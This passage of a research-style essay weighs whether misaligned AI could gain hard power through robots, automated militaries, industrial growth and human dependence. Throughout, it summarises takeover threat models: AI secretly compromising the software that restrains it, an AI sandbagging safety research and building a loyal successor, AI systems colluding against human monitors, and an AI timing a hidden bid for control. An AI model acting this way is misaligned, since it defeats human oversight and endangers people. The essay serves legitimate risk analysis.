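Control might not have to be that complete. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's talk noted that the Spaniards at first left most local power structures in place, and collected tribute and labour through rulers whom people already obeyed. Dyck reports Restall's view that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. An AI that wanted only to keep its servers running could tolerate much disobedience elsewhere. But its servers would depend on power lines, replacement parts and skilled workers spread over a wide area, and a small resistance could seriously damage those.

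Even if surveillance shows the AI where the resistance is, someone still has to make the arrests and guard the power stations. If humans do this work, the AI's control lasts only as long as they obey, and they could turn against it together. Robots that could do the same work would remove this weakness, but somebody would have to build them.

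## The view that people would build the machines themselves

People may build robots without an AI prompting them, because robots would make money for companies and strengthen armies. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers it a reasonable default that people will do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful. Companies would let AI take part in major decisions and operate cars and robots, and armies might let it fly drones. A misaligned AI could then gain control of machines by doing its job well.

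Shulman described to Patel how this could end. AI systems have compromised the software meant to restrain them. Because nobody has noticed, people go on building chip factories, computers and robots with the AI's help, until AI operates far more equipment than people control directly. A government then gives an order to its largely automated military, which ignores it, and people have nothing left that could defeat that military. Shulman thought people might have built most of it in the preceding few months, because by then robots would be making robots.

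Patel doubted that anyone would be naive enough to give one AI access to every robot. Shulman replied that dividing access would not help if AI systems had designed the robots' software and made it vulnerable from the start. He added that a country without a robot army would have much the same problem, since AI would run its factories anyway. His argument assumes that the software controls have already failed without anyone noticing. If those controls still worked, a large robot workforce would be much less dangerous.

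### Why states might build what they fear

Shulman expects a reckless build-up only if the great powers fail to reassure one another. If one country industrialised with AI and robots while another held back, the first would grow so fast that the second would be helpless against it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the first country's economy could grow to 10, then 100, then 1,000 times the size of the second's.

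Shulman thinks the decision to build depends heavily on how close the race is. A country that is a year or two ahead can hold off on building a robot army that might later overthrow it. Once its rivals have nearly caught up, its leaders may decide that waiting is the greater danger. He sees the same problem among companies only months apart, since each can argue that its competitors would take the risk anyway. He wants governments to stop such races, but a government that restrains its own companies still has foreign rivals.

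Armies are already giving AI some of this work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have built AI command systems that assign tasks to drones, and have partnered with leading AI companies. An American military strategy for sharing information across the armed forces also covers nuclear command and control. The strategy is meant to help commanders decide faster, which is still very different from creating an army that could refuse orders. Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulated crises in which some language models disobeyed their supervisor and launched nuclear strikes. These experiments involved no real weapons and used models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence of what a deployed system would do.

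States could agree to avoid the race if each could check that the others were complying. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from nuclear arms control, in which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Russian missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can detect whether an AI is dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that it should be relatively easy to track where chips are and whether they are switched on, but harder to tell what they are computing. A treaty limiting the number of chips would therefore be easier to enforce than one limiting what AI systems could do.

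### How many AI workers there could be

Robots would need something to direct them, and AI labour could become plentiful before robots did. Karnofsky estimated in 2022 that the computing power used to train an AI system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people working at Intel or Google and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. He considered this only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, which could quickly bring their number into the billions.

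This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and he imagined that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 from a single enormous training run. The result depends entirely on the ratio between the computation used for training and the computation needed to run a copy. If training took a tenth as much computation and the amount needed to run a copy stayed the same, the company could run only about 30 million copies for a year.

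Other estimates start from the number of chips. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, may perform about as much computation as a human brain. Adding 10 million of them a year would then add the equivalent of 10 million brains to the existing 8 billion. (A large model may need hundreds of chips to hold its weights, as Shulman said elsewhere, but those chips can work on many tasks at once.) He had given Patel a much higher figure in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, where he supposed that each chip would do the work of 40 or more existing workers because it would run all week and have far more training than any person. A year's production of tens of millions of chips could then equal a workforce of hundreds of millions. Both figures depend on software being as efficient as the human brain, so they are estimates of what the chips might support, not of what today's models can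 do with them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, forecasts the AI workforce of a fictional company, OpenBrain. In September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of its best model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Their combined thinking time equals that of 15 million people working nonstop, or about 60 million working 40 hours a week. Yet they make the company's progress in AI methods only about 50 times faster, because they must share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Counting AI workers therefore exaggerates how much they could achieve, and it would exaggerate more for physical work, where they would also need machines.

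### How fast machines could build more machines

In 2025, *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimated how quickly those machines could multiply. Forethought expects an *industrial explosion*, meaning very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. It expects this growth to start later than rapid progress in AI and to be slower. A company can run millions of copies of a model as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to produce millions of robots, even with a perfect design. Forethought describes three stages.

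1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. Better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots gradually replace those workers. Few robots could copy themselves individually, but a whole network of factories could make all the parts for more robots and more factories.
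3. Very small machines build things at the atomic scale. Small objects can be faster to make, so growth could speed up again.

The estimate for the second stage is based on two calculations. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so if all its output were new buildings and equipment, these would double in about two years. Forethought thinks that better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. For the other calculation, Forethought considers a hypothetical robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would be expensive, so Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace costly human planning. The main text gives roughly one year for the first doubling, although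 the appendix ends with "a few years".

The growth could then accelerate. Using data from other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. It suggests that the number could eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can physically reproduce that fast, but not that anyone could design a factory that does.

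To see what this means for the vulnerable period, suppose an AI could do without people once there were about 1,000 times as many robots as when robots first took over all physical work. This number is invented. It amounts to about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In the last column of the table, the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is what Forethought would expect if robots improved about as fast as the economy as a whole has.

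| Time for the first doubling | Ten doublings at a constant pace | Ten doublings with acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10.8 years |
| 6 years, like the latest doubling of the world's robots | 60 years | 32 years |

If the doublings accelerate, the first three take more than half the total time. The vulnerable period would therefore be much shorter if existing factories could quickly supply the early robots. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a company with a superintelligence would probably buy car factories or form partnerships with them, since cars and robots need similar parts. The company would also employ millions of people, and the AI would coach unskilled workers through each step by phone. An AI that controlled an army might not need all ten doublings, because it could gain control of society while it still needed human labour.

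Forethought's estimate assumes that AI can already control robots about as well as people control their bodies, that materials do not run short, and that people allow the growth. No such growth is happening yet. Annual sales of new industrial robots have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021, according to the consultancy Deloitte. Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. But their makers could buy from suppliers in the rest of the economy, whereas a robot economy would eventually have to expand all of its suppliers at the same pace. Forethought acknowledges that one slow type of equipment could hold back everything else.

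Sceptics also expect building times, regulations and limited computing power to spread the change over decades, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. When 80,000 Hours raised a similar objection, Shulman granted that rich countries often restrict building, but he pointed to how fast cities have grown in China and Dubai and argued that governments would permit more construction if it paid much better. His reply addresses permits better than it addresses how long a complicated factory takes to build.

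### From a secret research system to a robot economy

In *AI 2027*, people hand over power before there are many robots. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is misaligned, but the company has only inconclusive evidence of this. After a whistleblower tells the press, the public is alarmed and foreign leaders demand a pause. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. By the middle of 2028 it is transforming the economy, and its human overseers almost always accept its recommendations.

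Kokotajlo thinks a robot economy could follow within months, starting with something like the wartime conversion of factories. He told Rodriguez that the economy might eventually double every few weeks or even every few hours, since grass can double in weeks and algae in hours. He offers these rates as an upper limit on what is physically possible and expects early growth to be much slower.

*AI 2027* describes faster AI progress than some of its authors expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain there that the authors' median dates for AI able to do roughly any mental work ranged from 2028 to 2035. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised that estimate to about 75 percent in July.

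By November their view had changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 percent. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

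The November update is about mental work rather than factories. If it is right, AI will have a large cognitive advantage sooner, but robots will not necessarily arrive any earlier. The vulnerable period could then start sooner and last longer, giving people more time to act if they realised they were in it.

### Losing control without a plot

Control could also pass to AI without any system planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. Workers spend what they earn, so companies produce what workers want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to avoid alienating too many of them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on human labour may give people more influence than voting and consumer choice do.

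AI could gradually remove this dependence. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that did not, and a state that relied on human soldiers and officials would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and tend to listen to them less. They add that police and soldiers can refuse an order or let a hated government fall, and that automated forces would remove this protection. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asked, so the danger here, unlike in Shulman's scenario, is that the machines obey. People might still be physically able to switch off the servers, but they would no longer control the institutions that could order it, and their food and income might depend on keeping the servers running.

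Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed and resisted, a remedy in one area can weaken their position in another. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, people would be better off but would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend some of their profits from AI on influencing politics and public opinion.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. Borrowing an image from a history of warfare, he compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through. He adds that people respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will,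 and fear of AI could likewise provoke strikes, new laws or political conflict long before AI has taken over.

The objection is a fair criticism of a forecast, since nobody can assume that billions of people will stay passive. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they claim that competition would defeat it. Jedlička's examples show that people can change the course of a technology, but they don't show that people would do so in every country at once. A country that rejected AI might preserve its own institutions and still lose power to one that did not. Jedlička also doesn't say that resistance would make the transition safe, and he thinks the conflict over AI's expected arrival could be among the most serious disruptions.

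### Waiting or acting early

A misaligned AI that planned a takeover would have to decide when to stop cooperating. If it waited, people would keep building machines for it. Karnofsky compares such systems to a population that does not revolt until it sees a chance to win together. He would expect some warning signs, but notes that revolutions can go from apparent calm to open fighting very quickly. He also imagines that people would catch a few AI systems misbehaving and that the world would keep using AI anyway.

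*AI 2027* gives two reasons why its AI systems do not act early. Agent-4 has no need to escape, because its developers trust it to design the next model. Agent-5 could probably attempt a coup by the end of 2027, but people might still switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence by giving good advice.

An AI that waits also faces the dangers that Shulman named, which are discovery and replacement by a newer generation of AI. Agent-4 can accept a successor because it works out how to give that successor the goals Agent-4 wants. An AI that could not do this would have limited time to act, and might have to act while people could still destroy its servers.

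The speed of the industrial explosion matters to this choice because it affects the risk of discovery. Suppose people had a 20 percent chance each year of discovering the plan. An AI that needed 5.4 years, as in the fastest case in the table, would have about a 30 percent chance of remaining undiscovered. That chance would fall to about 11 percent if it needed ten years and about 1 percent if it needed twenty. The real risk would vary from year to year, and it might fall as people came to trust the AI, but slow factories would still help people because the AI would have to keep its secret for longer.

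Throughout that time, the AI would have to keep satisfying its human evaluators, who, as Shulman pointed out, would also reward it for exposing a conspiracy. *AI 2027* shows how difficult this could be. Agent-4 does most of its tasks well because its developers would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful. It holds back on the small part of safety research that might expose it or solve the problem, and on research that would lead to its own replacement. Its developers then find that adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to do them badly. The company's leaders do not act on this evidence. The scenario is fiction, and both the clue and the response are invented, but it illustrates that discovering an AI's sabotage protects people only if someone is willing to stop the AI.

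### Would AI systems join one another?

Some safety plans use one AI to watch another, because people would find a plot more easily if other AI systems reported it. Such plans would fail in Shulman's scenario, where all the AI systems want a takeover, and he thinks it would be very hard to stop them from communicating. Karnofsky doubts that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. He likewise supposes that they would take the same side, so that only the total strength of AI compared with humanity's would matter.

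Both arguments depend on the AIs sharing goals, or at least an interest in winning. One reason they might is that there may be few different AI minds. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that between one and five companies might each run a million copies of one to three leading models. By his count, only about ten minds would then matter. Copies of the same model would probably have much the same goals, so they would have little reason to betray one another.

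AI models might differ in whether they report each other to people or cooperate. In *AI 2027*, the older Agent-3 reports the suspicious results about Agent-4, whereas Agent-4 cooperates with Agent-5 because it built Agent-5 to serve it. Shulman also considers AI factions that are bad at coordinating, and compares them to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that attacks one neighbour risks being killed, and if it wins, it has removed only one of many competitors. Such factions might avoid fighting each other, but reporting a rival to people would be much less dangerous.

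An older model would also have reason to distrust a newer one. If it helped a more capable model take over, it could not enforce a promise to share the gains, the same problem Mohseni finds in bargains between people and AI. The older model might do better by exposing the plan, if people could check its claims and could still shut the newer model down.

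## The view that cognitive advantage does not convert easily

The three views described so far all assume that a large enough cognitive advantage will somehow produce physical power. Sceptics doubt this. Some argue that an AI would lack robots and practical know-how, or that it would still have to run experiments. Others give more general reasons, which would apply even to an AI that had good robots and needed few experiments.

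### Power that people give and power that an AI takes

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that writers on superintelligence confuse it with intelligence. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they argue that this capability has to turn into power before people lose control. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent this, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from becoming powerful.

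Narayanan and Kapoor propose mostly ordinary methods of controlling AI. A company can give an AI access only to the data and tools its task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. It can also monitor the AI, install automatic cut-offs and make important actions reversible. They expect organisations to try an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

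Competition might lead companies to skip these precautions, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that careless companies have often done badly in the market. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had observed that hospitals and courts often still rely on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project answers that doctors have gone around their institutions, and cites a study in which 76 percent of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This is good evidence that people will use AI without waiting for permission, but weaker evidence that they will give up control,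 because a doctor who asks for a second opinion still decides on the treatment.

Which organisations adopt AI matters more for hard power than how many do. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Their analysis therefore does not cover the automated armies that matter most in Shulman's scenario.

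Trials on minor tasks would also work best against an AI that misbehaved openly, since one that hid its goals could pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to help detect lies. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls would be valuable while AI was close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against anything much more capable. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which may have excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its staff work for the enemy.

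Narayanan and Kapoor are also confident because they do not expect AI to become much more capable than people who use AI. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits performance in both areas and humans have nearly reached that limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then found ways of combining many people's forecasts that did better still.

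Even if the prediction about persuasion proved correct, it would not rule out most of the scenarios in which an AI gains power through people. A technician who is well paid to install servers is not acting against his own interests. A government that trades land for advanced technology is not doing so either, as far as it can tell. The AI would need to hide the work's purpose, which is a different skill from persuading people to harm themselves.

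Slow adoption would still help, because it would give people more time before AI ran the economy. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can spread gradually without resembling earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves now acknowledge a limit to the argument from slow adoption, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They are discussing people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI that breaks into computers instead of waiting for someone to give it access.

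Their answer to such attacks is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their first essay, they argued that better-protected infrastructure would help against misaligned AI as well as human attackers. In the 2026 essay, they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming and say that hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended systems are at real risk. Institutions can therefore limit the power they give an AI, but limiting what it takes depends on defences that are still incomplete.

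### Planning in an unpredictable world

An AI that got past those defences would still need to use its abilities well over months or years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass today's human performance in programming, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it would have much advantage in long-term strategy.

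Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the distant future is hard to predict, however clever the forecaster is. A weather model easily beats a simple rule of thumb for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks for dates further ahead. They expect the same of forecasts about companies and countries, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen for a gain many moves later because it can work out the possible replies. Outside chess, a plan that depended on so many exact replies would probably fail.

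Barak and Edelman also think that most accounts of a takeover are wrong to imagine people facing an AI unaided, because people would have powerful AI tools of their own. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. They think the second company would have little advantage, if any. An AI adviser could explain how its proposal would increase sales, and the chief executive could check the explanation. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so people could use many ideas they would never have had themselves.

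To support their claim about strategy, Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2 above. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. The scores are weak evidence about AI, because boards choose executives for many other qualities and the range of human scores is narrow compared with the advantage a superintelligence would have. Average scores also rise with company size, from about 0.4 for heads of the smallest firms listed to 0.85 for the largest, so the ability the test measures may matter to leadership.

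A commenter on the essay replied that an AI would need to find only one long-term plan that gave it a significant advantage. It might not even need an intricate plan. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains power mostly by doing useful work and giving good advice while people build more machines. Unpredictable events would quickly ruin a plan that depended on forty exact moves, but they would do much less damage to a policy of gathering resources and waiting for an opportunity.

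The argument about AI tools also depends on whether people can trust the tools. Barak and Edelman think people could rely on "short-term" AI, which is trained to complete one task at a time, has no goals beyond it, and so would have no reason to help another AI take over. But if a hostile AI had secretly compromised these tools, as Shulman fears it might compromise the software meant to restrain it, people would be relying on tools that served that AI. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore much stronger if people have capable, trustworthy AI before they face a hostile one.

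#### What progress on long tasks changes

Barak and Edelman also gave a technical reason why AI might remain better at short tasks. An AI that learns by trial and error needs to succeed sometimes to find out what works. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. The AI would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would learn almost nothing from the longer task.

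AI has since improved at long tasks much faster than this calculation might suggest. METR's first study of the trend, in 2025, found that the length of tasks that leading models could manage was doubling about every seven months. Recently it has doubled about every four months. A model that could do eight hours of human work would need nine doublings to manage a task of about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. That would take three years at the recent pace, or a little over five at the earlier one. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but the progress so far is strong evidence that developers can find ways around the problem of dead ends, for example by training on shorter tasks whose skills carry over to longer ones.

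The implications of this progress for strategy are less clear. METR's trend comes largely from software tasks whose results a computer can check. Barak and Edelman would call even a very long task of this kind short-term, because people can judge the result by looking at the finished program, whereas people would have to wait years to learn whether a strategy for a company or a country had worked. Models also still do less well at work that calls for judgment. So the evidence has weakened the case that AI can't carry out long projects, but AI may still have a much smaller advantage in deciding which projects are worth doing.

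The two abilities partly overlap. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that scientists and engineers need long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. An AI good enough to lead research programmes would have some of the skill that Barak and Edelman expected to remain mostly human.

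### Many steps and several routes

Even a good strategist can fail if too many things have to go right. In a typical takeover story, an AI has to acquire harmful goals, hide them, obtain money and helpers, use these to get equipment, and survive whatever people do when they find out. Sceptics complain that such stories often assume the difficult steps instead of explaining them. For example, the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in scientific progress, so huge numbers of AI researchers might speed up discovery less than expected. Governments can also freeze bank accounts, and an AI that relied on a human to represent it would be vulnerable if that person changed sides.

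A takeover can be unlikely even if each of these problems is solvable. If a plan has *n* steps and each has probability *p* of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole plan succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A plan with five steps, each with a 70 percent chance, has about a 17 percent chance of success.

This calculation is correct for one plan, but an AI may have several ways to reach the same end. It might gain control through an automated army, through a government that depended on its advice, or through a hidden site where allies kept its servers running. If there are *m* independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᵐ*. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the result depends on how the steps are combined.

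| Arrangement of the steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One route with five steps at 70 percent each | 17 percent |
| Three independent routes of that kind | 42 percent |
| Three such routes that share their first two steps | 35 percent |
| One route whose first step has a 70 percent chance and whose other four have 90 percent | 46 percent |

The third row is more realistic than the second, because every route requires an AI that wants to take over and that people have failed to stop. The fourth row shows what happens if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. An AI that had already deceived its developers and recruited a government would probably be very capable, so its chance of completing the remaining steps would be higher than it seemed at the start.

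In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog broke the risk from superintelligent AI into five steps. According to a reply by Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the blogger gave a 90 percent chance that people would build superintelligent agents. He then gave a 30 percent chance that ordinary training would fail to align them, a 30 percent chance that better methods would fail too, a 40 percent chance that people would not shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that it could then defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.6 percent, which the blogger still considers appallingly high.

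His estimate lends little support to the view that cognitive advantage is hard to convert into power. His total is low almost entirely because he is hopeful about alignment and an early shutdown. He thinks an AI that got past those obstacles would probably win, and even if he were certain that it would, his total would rise only to 3.2 percent.

Harms objects that the chain leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an AI that obeys them, or a gradual loss of human influence. He also thinks people tend to choose moderate probabilities for steps they know little about, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. He shows that the same method can just as easily make disaster look likely. If someone gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent sounds reasonable, the chance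 of surviving all hundred is about 37 percent.

The blogger replies that he did account for the earlier steps when he estimated the later ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Both points are fair. A list of steps helps people see where they disagree, but the answer depends on the numbers they use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied a series of steps and got about 5 percent. Nate Soares made a similar calculation with three steps and got 77 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he writes that even this seems a bit low, partly because his three steps don't cover every way a catastrophe could happen. But he attributes most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's to disagreement about the facts.

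### Why extinction is harder than control

A team at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, has examined the last step, in which an AI defeats humanity, more closely than most researchers have. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

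To test the hypothesis, the team took three dangers commonly regarded as threats to human existence and analysed how an AI might exploit each of them. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They counted only human extinction, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not qualify. An event that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

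The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but they could not rule it out. An AI would have to do four things: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that created the threat, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after the society that supported it had begun to collapse. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

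Only the first of these requirements concerns the AI's goals. The other three closely resemble what Shulman thinks an AI would need to gain hard power, namely control of machines, influence over people and independence from human labour. Much of the difficulty that Vermeer's team found therefore lies in gaining hard power. An AI that already had it would be much closer to meeting the team's requirements.

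Critics of the RAND study make the related point that an AI could take control without first wiping out humanity. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered soon afterwards. An AI that gained lasting control in a similar way could take its time deciding what to do with humanity. The critics also object that a superintelligence would not be limited to the three dangers the team chose.

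They are right that takeover requires far less killing than extinction, and a study of extinction cannot show that takeover is equally hard. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded their country and could bomb more cities. An AI in the vulnerable period would have no such army, and the people it threatened could still destroy its servers. The Dutch surrender shows how little violence a conqueror may need once it has hard power, but an AI would first have to acquire that power.

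## When AI could keep itself running without people

An AI could defeat humanity and still fail soon afterwards, because people do the physical work that keeps it running. Yudkowsky claimed in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone at once in an economy like today's would probably doom itself as well.

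### What AI needs from people

Electricity is the most urgent need. People operate the power plants that supply data centers, and parts of the grid keep breaking. Chips wear out more slowly. AI Impacts puts the working life of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, at about five to seven years. An AI population running on 10 million GPUs would need 1.4 million to 2 million new ones a year to stay the same size.

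Making a chip is much harder than repairing a power line. Miners extract very pure quartz, other companies turn it into silicon wafers, and chip factories (fabs) use lithography machines to etch circuits into the wafers. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are spread around the world, so production also depends on transport. Engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and experience, which other organisations have found difficult to copy.

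AI Impacts concludes that an AI could not be confident of replacing all these people until it had tried. Robots with hands as good as human ones would help, but they would still need to learn each trade, as people do. An AI that killed its maintainers first would be risking its survival on untested skills. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, which would need to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts admits that some people commit murder-suicide, but points out that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power.

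The AI could practise keeping itself running before it had to do so without people. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice a hidden goal. That is reassuring only if the practice looks suspicious. If chip makers and power companies were already automating their work to save money, as in Shulman's scenario, they would be asking the AI to do these tasks.

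The AI might also persuade or force skilled workers to keep working until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need specialists all over the world to cooperate, which is harder than winning over a few chosen people. A commenter on the essay objected that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it doesn't consider the partial solutions that an AI in this position would look for. The commenter agreed that the AI would need people for some period, but thought the interesting question was how long, which AI Impacts does not estimate. Its argument implies that a sudden extinction is unlikely in the near future, but an AI could still take control and keep people at work.

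### Self-sufficient AI and the steps towards it

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines the term as AI systems together with the chips, factories, mines, power plants and robots they would need to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. If every human suddenly died, these AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely.

The ability to run a power plant with robots would not be enough to keep an AI running without people, as Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. If people were still running the plant when they died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. AIs might at first grow in number by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but after that they would need more chips. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials and sources of energy, cope with their own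 pollution and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

In January 2026 Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She sees self-sufficiency as a condition for human extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before achieving it would also destroy themselves. The RAND team likewise treated an AI's ability to keep operating after society collapsed as a condition for extinction. But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

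She later described three milestones in Planned Obsolescence. Each compares how much a sector produces with and without people.

| Milestone | What would happen if people stopped working in the sector |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would collapse, but machines would still produce something |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if people lost the AI systems instead |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

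Farming has not reached adequacy, because it would produce nothing without people to drive the tractors, even though it would lose well over 90 percent of its output without machines. Chess has reached supremacy. The best a person can do with a chess program is accept every move it suggests, which adds nothing.

Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, the factories that equip them, and power plants. She expected AI to reach research adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been shocked if it already had. People might not notice, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that. By then, AI should need far less data to learn a new skill, so production adequacy, parity and supremacy would depend mostly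 on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports her median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. The essay also gives its own dates of early 2031 and late 2034 for similar milestones, although the second also requires AI to be more valuable than people at winning wars. Both forecasts were made in early 2026, before Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened theirs.

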